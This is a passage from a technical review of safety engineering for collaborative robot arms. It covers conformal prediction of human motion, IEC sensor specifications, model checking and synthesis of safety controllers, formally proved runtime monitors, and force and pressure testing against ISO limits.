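$$P(u \mid x) \propto e^{\beta Q(x,u)}$$

where Q is higher for steps that lead more directly to the goal. A large β gives a narrow prediction that points straight at the goal, and a β near zero makes every direction equally likely. The software updates its estimate of β after each observed step, so the prediction soon widens when the person does something the model can't explain.

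The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them against a simulated drone. In one scene, people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model. With an adjustable β, the drone almost always kept a safe distance, and it reached its goal sooner than with a fixed high or low β.

The drone's planner limited collision risk to 1%, but it applied this limit to the single most dangerous moment, not to the whole flight. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and argue that constant replanning makes up for it. The planner would accept a flight that has 20 moments with a risk of 0.9% each, although the total risk could be anything from 0.9% to 18%. The probabilities also come from the model, so an event with a predicted chance of 1% may happen much more often.

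### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids that problem by sizing the region from measured errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) dates the version that most robot planners use, split conformal prediction, to work by Vladimir Vovk, Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou in 2002. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the general procedure. For the bench, it would work like this:

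1. Record many reaches by workers, and divide them into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train a predictor on the training set only.
3. Run it on each of the n calibration reaches and note the error, which is the distance between the predicted and the actual position of the hand.
4. Sort the errors and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the tolerated chance of a miss and the brackets mean rounding up.
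5. In use, draw a ball with that error as its radius around each new prediction.

With 999 calibration reaches and an α of 1%, the rank is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 14 cm, every ball has a radius of 14 cm.

The guarantee requires the calibration errors and the new error to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 1,000 errors is equally likely. As *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains, the new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The chance that it is among the smallest 990 is therefore 99%. This holds even if the predictor is poor, but the balls are then larger.

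The 99% is an average over all reaches at the bench. Suppose one reach in eleven is a hurried grab. The balls could contain the hand in 99.9% of ordinary reaches but only 90% of grabs, which are probably more dangerous, and the average would still be 99%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee the chosen rate for each individual case without further assumptions about the data.

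The 99% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce balls that are too small. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter version whose guarantee holds, with a chosen confidence, for the particular set used. For a 1% miss rate at 99% confidence, its formula requires more than 23,000 recordings.

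### When the robot changes how people move

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) built such regions into a planner for robots and cars moving among pedestrians. They allowed a 5% chance of a breach over a whole trip, which left 0.25% for each of 20 time steps. In their first test, the simulated pedestrians stayed inside the regions throughout 498 of 500 scenes. In a driving simulator, the car broke its distance limit in one of 100 runs.

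The proof assumes that the robot's movements don't change how people move. That is reasonable for a car that keeps well away from pedestrians, but not for an arm that hands someone parts. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) stresses that the calibration errors must be representative of those in actual use. If smaller balls let the planner move the arm faster on the bench, the worker may start to lean away or reach in earlier, and the recordings made beside the slower arm no longer apply.

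Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose a way around this circular dependence. The robot starts with a region large enough to be safe, repeats its plan many times and records how people respond. Software then calculates a new region from the recordings. Before the plan changes, the software adds a margin for how much the change could alter people's movements.

The researchers tested the method only on simulated pedestrians and drones. The margin depends on a limit on how strongly people react to a small change in the robot's motion. Such a limit would be hard to justify for a real worker, who may ignore an arm 30 cm away but flinch when it comes within 25 cm.

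### Predicting a whole body from cameras

In the camera-based version of SARA shield, Thumm and colleagues replaced the worst-case balls with conformal ones. One neural network locates 13 body joints in two camera images, which the software combines to get 3D positions. A second network uses the last two seconds of movement to predict each joint's position, and the uncertainty of that prediction, at ten moments over the next 0.4 s. If the arm needs longer than 0.4 s to stop, the balls grow at 2.0 m/s for the remaining time.

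The calibration score is the error divided by the predicted uncertainty:

$$A = \frac{\lVert p - \hat{p} \rVert}{\sqrt{\lambda_{max}(C)}}$$

Here p is the joint's actual position, p̂ is the predicted one, and the denominator is the largest standard deviation in any direction under the predicted covariance matrix C. A ball is therefore larger when the network predicts a larger error, for example when something partly hides the hand. The team set the tolerated chance of a miss to 0.01% for each joint at each moment, and tested the system on Human3.6M, a public dataset of recorded human movement.

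| How the team sized the balls | Joints outside their ball | Median volume | 95th percentile of volume | Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, growing at 2.0 m/s | 0.0005% | 0.686 m³ | 3.24 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, separate threshold for each joint and moment | 0.016% | 0.090 m³ | 0.65 m³ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one threshold for all | 0.0001% | 0.413 m³ | 6.35 m³ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
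| Predicted uncertainty without calibration | 0.68% | 0.011 m³ | 0.17 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

With separate thresholds, the median ball is 7.6 times smaller in volume than under the worst-case model, which uses the hand speed from ISO 13855. For an arm, distance matters more than volume, and the radius falls only by about half, from 0.55 m to 0.28 m. The bench arm could still work about 27 cm closer to the worker's hand.

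The network's forecasts seem to contribute only part of this gain. Their average error 0.4 s ahead was 69 mm. In an earlier study, assuming that the person stays still gave an error of 88 mm, although the two figures cover different sets of joints. Much of the gain probably comes from measuring how far people usually move in 0.4 s instead of allowing for 0.8 m every time.

Without calibration, the bound allows a dangerous failure every 62 hours. Even the calibrated balls missed 0.016% of joint positions, above the target of 0.01%. The calibration recordings came from one person and the test recordings from another, so the two sets were probably not quite exchangeable.

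### Where the hourly figure comes from

A missed joint is dangerous only if the arm then touches the person. To get a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHd), Thumm and colleagues therefore multiplied three numbers:

| Factor | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per hour | 900,000 | One check every 4 ms |
| Chance that at least one joint is outside its ball | at most 0.013 | Human3.6M test recordings |
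| Chance that such a miss leads to contact | at most about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | Simulated placements around an arm |
| Product | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | |

For the third factor, the team took the 436 failed predictions from the test and replayed them at random positions around a simulated arm, 265 billion times in all. In four placements, the arm touched the person during a motion that the shield had approved. That is a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ with the allowance for chance. The team states the product of the factors with 99.999% confidence, and it falls just inside the range for performance level d, which ends at 10⁻⁶.

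If every miss caused harm, level d would require a miss rate of about 10⁻¹² per check. The 5% per trip that Lindemann and colleagues chose is typical of planning papers, and even their 0.25% per time step is more than two billion times too high. A conformal guarantee of 10⁻¹² requires about a trillion recordings, so better calibration couldn't achieve the required rate. A camera that takes 25 images a second would need more than 1,000 years to collect them, and neighbouring images show almost the same movement.

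The third factor therefore almost entirely determines the hourly figure, which depends far more on where the simulated person stands than on how well the network predicts.

### How far the figure applies to the bench

In the simulation, the person was always within 10 m of the robot but spent only 2.3 minutes of each hour in its workspace. The bench worker may be within the arm's reach all day. If contacts rise in proportion to time in the workspace, the bound becomes 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which falls in level a. Even 2.5 minutes an hour there would put the bound above the limit for level d.

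Some of this is excess caution. The cameras deliver only 90,000 images an hour, so about ten checks in a row use the same prediction, and the calculation may count one failure several times. But even a tenfold reduction would leave the bench at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, outside level d. The version with one threshold for all joints would stay within level d, at about 5 × 10⁻⁷. However, its largest balls are bigger than those of the worst-case model, so the arm would sometimes have to keep farther away than before.

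The bound also covers only prediction errors, not failures elsewhere in the chain from sensor to motor. Adding the 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ that Universal Robots gives for its arms' safety functions brings the total to 1.13 × 10⁻⁶, which is too high for level d even without counting the cameras and the computer.

The test data also had no movements faster than 2.0 m/s, and the system assumes that exactly one person is present throughout. Thumm and colleagues leave the case where people enter or exit the workspace to future work, but the bench worker enters and exits every time a jam needs clearing.

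Unusual images are another weak point. The team set the monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs so strictly that it rejects about 10% of normal ones, yet it still accepted the inputs behind 434 of the 436 failed predictions. In separate tests, it almost perfectly distinguished the training images from pictures of tigers, and real movements from shuffled ones. A worker in a bulky apron, half hidden by the robot's arm, would be a harder case.

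The team also tested the system on a real arm, which in every trial stopped before the operator could reach it. They don't report the number of trials. They also used a single depth camera in these trials instead of two colour cameras, so the error rates from the dataset may not apply. They describe their bound as necessary but not sufficient for level d, which the single-channel design can't reach by itself.

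### Qualifying a sensor that protects people

A sensor whose components rarely fail can still miss a dark sleeve against a dark floor, so the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes separate requirements for sensors. Its IEC 61496 series covers established devices such as light curtains and laser scanners and grades them as type 2, 3 or 4. The tests represent indoor industrial conditions and use objects with the size and reflectivity of parts of an adult's body.

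IEC TS 61496-4-3 extends the series to stereo cameras. The current edition (IEC, 2022) requires the device to respond whenever a test piece of the stated size is anywhere in the detection zone, moving or still. Testers use black, grey, white and reflective pieces and vary the lighting and background. A tolerance zone lies just outside the detection zone. Detection is less certain there, and the integrator has to allow for this zone when calculating the separation distance. If an object close to the lens weakens detection, the device must sense this and lock out.

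This specification doesn't cover complex classification of objects or moving cameras, so it excludes a camera on the arm. Parma and colleagues link it to certified tracking of people, but its tests check only whether a device detects an object of a certain size in a zone. They don't check whether the device can tell a hand from an elbow or predict where either will be in 0.4 s.

IEC TS 62998-1 covers sensors that don't fit the series, such as radar, combinations of several sensors, and devices that classify objects. IEC (2019) wrote it because the general standards for safety controls give too little guidance on whether a sensor can detect what it should in difficult conditions. The specification defines performance classes that correspond to the levels in ISO 13849-1 and lists tests for environmental influences indoors and outdoors.

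Under IEC TS 62998-1, a sensor can report a measurement together with its confidence, and the specification sets a minimum probability that the stated range contains the true value. A conformal ball is a result of this kind, so this looks like the most suitable specification for a system like the one Thumm and colleagues built. A later part, IEC (2023), gives guidance on sensor technologies and algorithms.

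All three documents on newer sensors are technical specifications, which IEC publishes when a subject is still developing or a full standard lacks support. The working group for stereo cameras recommended independent expert review, and considered the devices unsuitable for safety use if the review could not establish high confidence in them.

Most research systems are far from that point. The review *Perception and Computation for Speed and Separation Monitoring Architectures* lists the computing hardware of 31 of them, 25 of which used a PC. For now, the bench's integrator could use a qualified scanner or stereo camera for the protective stop and put the predicted balls in the planner, where a miss would cause a few seconds of waiting.

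## Proofs, model checking and simulation before use

A scanner that detects the worker every time may still not protect them if the control logic does not respond to its signal when it should. Engineers can look for such mistakes before anyone enters the cell by analysing a mathematical model of the installation or by running its software in a simulation.

### What each method takes in and delivers

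| Method | What the engineer supplies | What the method delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A model with a finite number of states, and a requirement in temporal logic | Confirmation that every run of the model meets the requirement, or a counterexample |
| Probabilistic model checking | The same, with probabilities for the steps between states | The probability that the requirement holds |
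| Theorem proving | Definitions, a statement about them, and a proof | Confirmation by software that the proof is correct, even for infinitely many cases |
| Simulation-based testing | The robot's control code, a simulated world and automatic checks | Passes and failures for the runs tried, and a measure of what those runs covered |

A model checker searches every state, so its model has to leave out most physical detail. A simulation can include forces, shapes and the robot's real software, but it covers only the runs somebody tries. SARA shield also uses a formal method, but its reachable sets describe continuous positions and speeds.

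### A model of the bench with six states

Suppose the bench arm is moving, waiting for a part, or stopped by the separation stop. The worker is either away or near, where "near" means inside the separation distance. That makes six combinations. One thing changes at a time, under four rules:

- The worker can come near or move away at any time.
- If the worker comes near while the arm is moving, the arm stops.
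- A stopped arm starts again once the worker is away.
- A moving arm waits if no part is ready, and a waiting arm moves when a part arrives.

The arm must never move while the worker is near. In temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, this requirement is

$$G\,\neg(\text{arm} = \text{moving} \wedge \text{worker} = \text{near})$$

where G means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The model checker starts with the arm moving and the worker away, applies every possible rule in every state it reaches, and finds a counterexample:

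| Step | Arm | Worker | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Moving | Away | Start |
| 1 | Waiting | Away | No part is ready |
| 2 | Waiting | Near | The worker reaches in, and the stop doesn't trigger because the arm isn't moving |
| 3 | Moving | Near | A part arrives |

The STPA analysis found this same danger, in which the worker mistakes a waiting arm for a stopped one. The engineer can change the last rule so that a waiting arm moves only if the worker is away. The checker then reaches five of the six states but not the forbidden one, so the requirement holds for every sequence of events in the model, of any length.

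An arm that never moves would also meet this requirement. Engineers therefore add liveness requirements, under which something useful must eventually happen:

$$G\,F\,(\text{arm} = \text{moving})$$

Here F means "eventually", so the arm must always move again at some point. Even the corrected model fails this, because the worker could stay near the arm forever. The engineer has to add the assumptions that the worker eventually leaves for long enough and that parts keep arriving.

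The arm in the model stops instantly, but the real arm takes 0.55 s to stop, and the separation distance has to allow for that time. Recording the distance in centimetres up to 3 m would increase the number of states from six to 900, and each additional quantity would multiply it again. Models of this kind are therefore used mostly to check the order of events.

### Generating a controller from a table of hazards

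Software can also search for a controller that meets the requirements, so the engineer doesn't have to write rules and then repair them. Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues did this for the spot-welding cell with the shared workbench in *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022), extending the method from *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*.

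The engineer starts with a table of hazards, such as an operator standing close to the welding spot during welding. For each hazard, the engineer records how the sensors detect it, how the controller could respond and when work may resume. Possible responses include stopping, limiting force, monitoring separation and telling the operator to leave. Each response causes some lost work or annoyance.

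The program YAP combines this table with a description of the work to form a Markov decision process. Two other tools, PRISM and evoChecker, search it for controllers with good trade-offs between productivity, risk and nuisance. The engineer can also set requirements in temporal logic, for example that the controller must deal with every active hazard with at least a chosen probability.

With three hazards in the model, the average chance of returning from a hazardous state to a safe one without an accident was 87% without a safety controller and 97% with one. Gleirscher and colleagues describe this as a 77% reduction in accidents. But the lowest chance for any hazardous state was 63% with or without the controller.

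They also compared different responses, using their own units for productivity and risk:

| Operator and robot both at the workbench | Operator enters the cell | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| Limit force | Stop | 44.75 | 9 |
| Stop | Monitor separation | 48.15 | 59 |
| Limit force | Monitor separation | 51.42 | 68 |
| No safety controller | No safety controller | 64.19 | 291 |

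Limiting the robot's force at the workbench, while still stopping it when anyone enters the cell, raises productivity by 21% compared with always stopping and adds little risk. Monitoring separation in the cell as well adds another 15%, but makes the risk more than seven times as high.

The team translated a controller into ordinary program code and tested it in a digital twin, a simulation with the same software interfaces as the real cell. In 100 tests, an operator reached across the workbench and then walked to the welder, with random pauses. The controller handled every hazard, and the tests covered every situation on the team's list.

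The team then simulated two operators at once. The controller responded to the one at the workbench but not to the other, who stood next to a working welder and received no warning. The researchers had modelled a single operator, who must leave the workbench before entering the cell. They regard a second operator as irrelevant to this process. They did not test the controller in the physical cell, partly because of Covid-19 restrictions.

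Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) have since applied the method to a mobile robot in *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*. The robot is an arm on a wheeled base that carries parts between machines. If the operator might be in the way, it can stop, slow down or take a detour. The model assigns stopping 20 units of delay and 0 of risk, slowing down 13 of delay and 2 of risk, and taking a detour 15 of delay and 1 of risk. The search chooses how often the robot should use each response, so the robot may stop on one occasion and only slow down on the next. A safety assessor could reasonably object to this variation. The researchers also assumed the hazard probabilities instead of measuring them.

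Translating a verified controller into code can introduce errors. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (Gleirscher and Peleska, 2021) describes work in progress on tests that would show whether the code behaves as the model does. *Verification of deciding requirements* (Gleirscher and Calinescu) provides a practical guide for engineers who want to use the method.

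### Using three methods to correct one another

A model checker can report that a robot meets a safety requirement only because the model is wrong. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, therefore studied one handover task with a formal model, a simulation and experiments, and used disagreements among the results to find mistakes. Their robot, BERT 2, which has a humanoid upper body, holds out an object and lets go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling.

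The formal model gave a handover success rate of almost 100%. In the simulation, which ran the robot's real control code, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded, mainly because the robot kept dropping the object, a failure the formal model did not include. Ten volunteers then tried the real robot ten times each, and 88 of the 100 handovers succeeded. Two failures came from the grip and ten from sensors that missed the person's pull or hand.

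After the team adjusted the simulation to match these failures, 87.8% of 500 new runs succeeded. The control code crashed in one run, which had never happened in the experiments.

Putting the measured sensor errors into the formal model hardly changed its result. The model let the sensors retry until the robot gave up after 100 s, whereas the measured error rates were for whole handovers. The team then limited each sensor to one reading and added grip failures and the crash, and the revised model's result was 88.0%.

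This agreement is less impressive than it looks. The final figure from the model checker is just the product of the success rates that the team had put in for pressure sensing, location sensing, grip and software:

$$0.929 \times 0.969 \times 0.98 \times 0.998 = 0.880$$

The formal model therefore adds no independent evidence that the robot succeeds 88% of the time. Webster and colleagues give the average of the three methods as 87.9% ± 0.1%, but with only 100 real attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 80% to 93%. The comparison was more useful for finding errors, since it revealed the missing grip failures, the misused error rates and the crash.

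A later proposal, *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022), outlines how to apply the approach to autonomous vehicles.

### Measuring what the tests covered

Webster and colleagues based their simulation tests on *Coverage-Driven Verification* (Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues, 2015), which adapted a method from microchip design to robot handovers. A generator produces tests, a driver runs them, a checker looks for broken requirements, and a collector records which checks the tests triggered. In the version for BERT 2, the generator first chooses a sequence of human actions, such as activating the robot and pulling on the object. It then fills in details such as where the hand is and how hard the person pulls.

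The collector matters because a check does nothing until its starting condition occurs. A robot can pass every test of a requirement simply because no test triggered the check. The results for BERT 2 show such gaps:

| Requirement | Formal model | 500 simulated handovers | 100 real handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot must not release the object if the person isn't ready | Always holds | 53 checks, no failures | Never triggered |
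| The robot must release, refuse or time out | Holds with probability 99.8% | 500 checks, 1 failure | 93 checks, no failures |
| The robot must start at restricted speed | Not in the model | 500 checks, 63 failures | 98 checks, 20 failures |
| The robot's hand must stay below 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | Not in the model | Never triggered | 90 checks, no failures |

The formal model contained no speeds or distances, so it could not be used to check the two requirements most like the bench arm's limits. The simulated person never came within 10 cm of the robot, and the volunteers were always ready. Any one method alone would have left at least one of these requirements unchecked.

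A check can also test the wrong thing. The robot was supposed to hand over the object whenever the person was ready. It failed in 10 of 98 real handovers but in none of 446 simulated ones. The programmers had defined "ready" in the simulation as "the sensors report that the person is ready", so a sensor error could never count as a failure.

*Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015) continued this line of work. For their digital twin, Gleirscher and colleagues used situation coverage, a measure Rob Alexander and colleagues proposed in 2015. It counts combinations such as the operator reaching in during each of the robot's activities. *RoboFACTS* (2026), a framework for designing multi-robot trials in simulation and on hardware, also cites situation coverage. But engineers can count only the situations they have listed, and the list for the welding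 cell did not include a second operator.

### A safety monitor with a proof

Some researchers apply formal methods to software that runs while the robot works. The survey *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) cites work on agricultural robots that starts with model checking before use and continues with monitoring during operation. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a safety monitor written and proved in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

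The monitor takes in the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether anyone is present, the robot's operating mode and any emergency signal. It compares the measurements with stored limits, assigns a risk level, looks up which actions are allowed and chooses the mildest:

| Risk level | Cause | Allowed actions | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | None of the causes below | All four | Continue |
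| Warning | Person within the warning distance, or speed too high | Slow down, protective stop, emergency stop | Slow down |
| Danger | Person within the stop distance, or force too high | Protective stop, emergency stop | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |

Rashid proves these properties for every possible set of measurements and limits:

- The monitor always chooses an action that the policy allows.
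- It lets the robot continue without restriction only if it has classed the risk as safe.
- No allowed action is milder than the chosen one.
- The same inputs always lead to the same action.
- An additional violation never lowers the risk level.

A careful reader could confirm most of these from the table. The more useful result is that the proof is about the program itself, so there is no separate translation into code of the kind Gleirscher and Peleska want to test. Rashid also ran the monitor on seven example situations, and it chose the expected action each time.

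The proofs hold for every set of limits, including dangerous ones. If someone set the bench arm's warning distance to 0.2 m and its stop distance to 0.1 m, the monitor would class the risk as safe and let the arm continue at 1 m/s towards a worker 0.5 m away. But the arm needs 0.35 m to stop, and the worker can walk another 0.88 m in that time.

A proof that the monitor responds correctly to a limit therefore does not show that the limit is adequate. The bench arm's separation distance of 1.48 m depends on studies of how fast people walk and on the arm's braking rate, and a theorem about the monitor cannot confirm either. Rashid leaves the choice of limits to whoever sets up the application.

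Rashid also leaves out how the sensors produce their measurements. If a frozen camera keeps reporting that the worker is 3 m away, the monitor will correctly process a false distance. The monitor has not yet run on a physical robot or with live sensor data, so someone would still have to measure whether the arm stops in time.

The monitor also checks each set of measurements separately, so the theorems don't cover rules about sequences of events. One such rule is that the bench arm must stay stopped until a manual reset if the worker might be outside the scanner's field of view. Model checking is better suited to these rules.

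### Modelling people who make mistakes

A common objection to formal models is that real people don't behave as the models assume. Webster and colleagues set the probability that the person loses interest in the handover to zero, and they doubt that a model like theirs will ever capture the full complexity of human behaviour.

One answer is to let the person in the model take any of the modelled actions at any time, as the worker does in the six-state model of the bench. The model checker then covers impatient and forgetful workers without data on how often people behave that way. But it covers only the actions that the engineer has included. The worker in the bench model can come near or move away, but can't crawl under the scanner's detection zone.

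Other researchers model workers' mistakes explicitly, for example by describing the task as the worker should do it and then adding skipped, repeated or badly timed steps. Gleirscher and colleagues describe work by Askarpour and colleagues in which designers keep refining a controller until it handles the operator's modelled errors. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (2020) draws on task models, theories of cognition and methods for estimating human reliability. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) reviews the wider field, including models of human error.

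*Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues, 2020) includes human physiology in its model and uses many random runs to estimate the probability that a requirement holds. This method allows a more detailed model, but without the guarantee that comes from checking every state.

Probabilities of human error are hard to justify. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* uses probabilities of 10% that the operator knowingly enters the active cell, 5% that the range finder misses the operator, and 20% that an undetected hazard leads to an accident. Together, these give a 0.1% probability of an accident. If that applied to every cycle, a cell running one cycle a minute would have an accident about every two shifts. The researchers had no industrial data and call their probabilities "best guesses".

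In the 2022 version, most of the operator's choices are equally likely, so the 97% figure describes an operator who acts largely at random. Gleirscher and colleagues reply that their method depends more on the relative danger of activities than on exact probabilities. That is a good defence when an engineer uses the model to choose between two controllers, but it doesn't allow an assessor to convert the 97% into an hourly accident rate.

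For the bench, the integrator could do without these probabilities by checking only that no sequence of actions leads to the arm moving while a worker is nearby. Adding a second worker would increase the model's states from six to twelve, which a model checker can explore almost instantly, but the integrator would still have to find out whether a second worker ever comes near.

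## Measuring the finished installation

A proof or a simulation relies on figures such as the arm's braking rate, which can be confirmed only by measuring the finished installation. Clause 6 of ISO 10218-2 covers verification and validation, with separate headings for protective devices, the settings of safety functions, and biomechanical limits. ISO added two informative annexes. Annex H covers ways to check the design and protective measures, and Annex N covers how to validate applications that rely on limited force.

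The integrator confirms the settings first, because a contact test at the wrong speed setting is useless. The integrator then triggers each safety function, measures how the arm stops, and finally runs the contact tests.

### Settings and safety functions

The integrator checks the safety controller's settings, including the speed caps, zones, payload and tool position, against the risk assessment. A checksum, a short code that the controller calculates from its safety settings, makes later comparisons quick. If someone raises the bench arm's cap from 1 m/s to 1.5 m/s, the code changes. *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), a review of 68 studies, lists data checksums among the additions in the 2025 edition.

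A matching checksum shows only that the settings are the same as when the checksum was recorded. If the integrator entered the 2 kg payload as 0.2 kg and then recorded the checksum, it will match every day despite the error.

Next, the integrator can turn the specification of the separation stop into tests:

| Entry in the specification | Test on the bench | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Push a test piece into the scanner's field from every side | The arm stops each time |
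| Active in every pause | Enter the field while the arm waits for a part, then supply the part | The arm stays still |
| Response to a fault | Disconnect one of the scanner's two signal wires | The arm stops and will not restart |
| Loss of power | Cut the power in mid-swing | The brakes close |
| Restart | Leave the field towards a spot the scanner can't see | The arm waits for a manual reset |

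The test in the pause repeats the sequence that the model checker found, this time with the real wiring and software.

### Stopping time and distance

Robot makers commonly publish stopping data for 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum load, speed and reach. Those figures don't include the response time of the scanner or any controller the integrator added. The integrator therefore measures the time from when a test piece enters the scanner's field to when the arm is still.

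During the test, the arm should carry the heaviest part it handles at the highest speed the safety settings allow, stretched out as far as the task permits. Turning the base joint in that posture moves the most mass at the greatest distance from the axis. A downward movement needs its own test because gravity works against the brakes. A power cut also needs its own test because the brakes alone may have to stop the arm.

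Suppose the longest of ten stops on the bench takes 0.62 s instead of the assumed 0.55 s, because braking takes 0.47 s instead of 0.4 s. The worker can then walk 0.99 m before the arm stops, and the arm's braking distance grows from 0.20 to about 0.24 m. The separation distance rises from 1.48 to 1.63 m. If the bench has no room for the extra 15 cm, the integrator can keep the 1.48 m distance by lowering the arm's top speed to about 0.89 m/s.

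Averaging the ten stops would hide this problem if most of them took 0.55 s. The worker needs protection from the slow ones too.

### Choosing the contacts to test

The US trade group RIA (2018), in the technical report on which Annex N is based, warned against treating a force-limited robot as safe "out of the box". The risk assessment names the contacts that need a test. ISO/PAS 5672, published as ISO's *Robotics — Collaborative applications* (2023), contains the detailed method. In its final draft, ISO sorts contacts by whether the body part can move away and how the force develops:

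| Contact | Body part | Force over time | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Free | Rises slowly, then stays level | Usually unnecessary |
| Pinch | Trapped | Rises slowly, then stays level | Needed |
| Impact | Free | Peaks quickly, then falls to zero | Needed |
| Crush | Trapped | Peaks quickly, then pressure remains | Needed |

A body part counts as free only if the nearest fixed object is at least 500 mm away, although another standard gives more precise distances. Most contacts during the bench handover happen less than 500 mm from the bench, so the integrator should test them as trapped contacts, even if a worker could usually pull back.

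### A device that imitates a hand

The measuring device has a load cell behind a spring, with a soft pad in front and a pressure-sensitive film on the contact surface. The spring and pad compress roughly as the chosen body part would. A hard pad represents thin tissue over bone, and softer, thicker pads represent fleshier regions. For a hand, a force of 280 N compresses the 75 N/mm spring by 3.7 mm. In *Experimental Comparison of Biofidel Measuring Devices Used for the Validation of Collaborative Robotics Applications*, Zimmermann, Huelke and Clermont (2022) combined such a spring with a 7 mm layer of hard rubber.

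The draft of ISO/PAS 5672 approximates the stiffening of tissue under load with two straight lines, a shallow one followed by a steeper one:

$$F_1(d) = c_1(d-d_0), \qquad F_2(d) = c_2(d-d_1) + F_1(d_1)$$

Here d is the deformation, the force begins at d₀ and the tissue stiffens at d₁. The slopes c₁ and c₂ are the stiffness before and after d₁. To calibrate the device, a machine presses it at 1 mm/s up to the force limit for brief contact. The device may leave out the soft first part, which makes it stiffer than the body, but its second slope may be as low as 75% of the reference value. In the spring model, peak force grows with the square root of stiffness, so a device at that lower limit could read about 13% too low for a trapped hand.

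The device records force over time, and software filters out vibrations above about 100 Hz. The integrator compares the highest force in the first 0.5 s with the transient limit and any later force with the quasi-static limit. DGUV requires checking the highest local pressure as well as the total force in both phases.

### One test on the bench

Suppose the risk assessment names a gripper coming down on the back of a worker's hand. The integrator bolts the device to the bench at that spot, fits the 75 N/mm spring, and lets the arm descend at 0.25 m/s with a 2 kg part. The spring model predicts 237 N. The highest readings from several runs are:

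| Quantity | Reading | ISO limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force in the first 0.5 s | 262 N | 280 N | Pass |
| Force after 0.5 s | 0 N, because the arm has retreated | 140 N | Pass |
| Pressure in the first 0.5 s | 410 N/cm² | 380 N/cm² | Fail |

Every measured value has to stay within its limit, so the robot fails. The integrator rounds the edge of the gripper and then repeats the whole test, which the draft requires after any modification. The pressure drops to 290 N/cm², and the robot passes.

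This result covers one gripper, part, spot, direction and speed. A power cut during contact could stop the arm from retreating, leaving the hand under pressure. The integrator should test that case too, because passing would then probably depend on the 140 N limit.

A device bolted to the bench overstates the force on a hand that is free to move. ISO/PAS 5672 therefore has separate methods for free contact, using either a movable measuring unit or a fixed one with a conversion. In the spring model, the ratio of the two forces is

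$$\frac{F_{free}}{F_{fixed}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_H}{m_H+m_R}}$$

where m_H is the effective mass of the body part and m_R that of the robot. With 0.6 kg for the hand and 12 kg for the arm, the ratio is 0.22, so a reading of 262 N corresponds to about 57 N on a free hand. For a 40 kg chest it is 0.88. A mistake about whether the body part is free therefore matters far more for a hand than for a chest.

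### How far to trust a reading

Repeated impacts with the same equipment produce similar forces. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Petr Svarny and colleagues drove a UR10e arm down onto a measuring device three times at each position and speed. The standard deviation of the three readings averaged 1.1 N and never exceeded 3.9 N. Turning the arm's base to test other points on the same circle changed the force by at most 10 N.

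Measurements from different devices agree less well. Zimmermann and colleagues struck three commercial models with a pendulum at energies of 0.5 and 1 J. With the same settings, the peak forces differed by about 5% on average and by up to 10%, and the differences grew with softer pads. In one device, the part that moves on impact weighed about 1.5 kg. In fast tests on a linear motor, this part swung past its resting position and the device read 10% to 25% above the steady force. That error makes a robot look more dangerous than it is, so the robot is run more slowly than necessary, with no loss of safety.

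The 262 N reading on the bench is therefore too close to the limit. Another device might show a reading 10% higher, at 288 N, and the robot would fail. Lowering the speed from 0.25 to 0.24 m/s would reduce the reading to about 252 N and leave room for that difference.

Hartmann and colleagues describe a much larger disagreement, with force peaks often varying by hundreds of newtons between devices and laboratories. The controlled comparison by Zimmermann and colleagues doesn't support that for devices with the same settings. Differences that large more plausibly come from the mounting, the spring or the robot's posture. In *Analysis of Interlaboratory Safety Related Tests in Power and Force Limited Collaborative Robots*, Scibilia, Valori and colleagues (2021) set up a comparison between laboratories because users still had no clear procedure for reliable tests.

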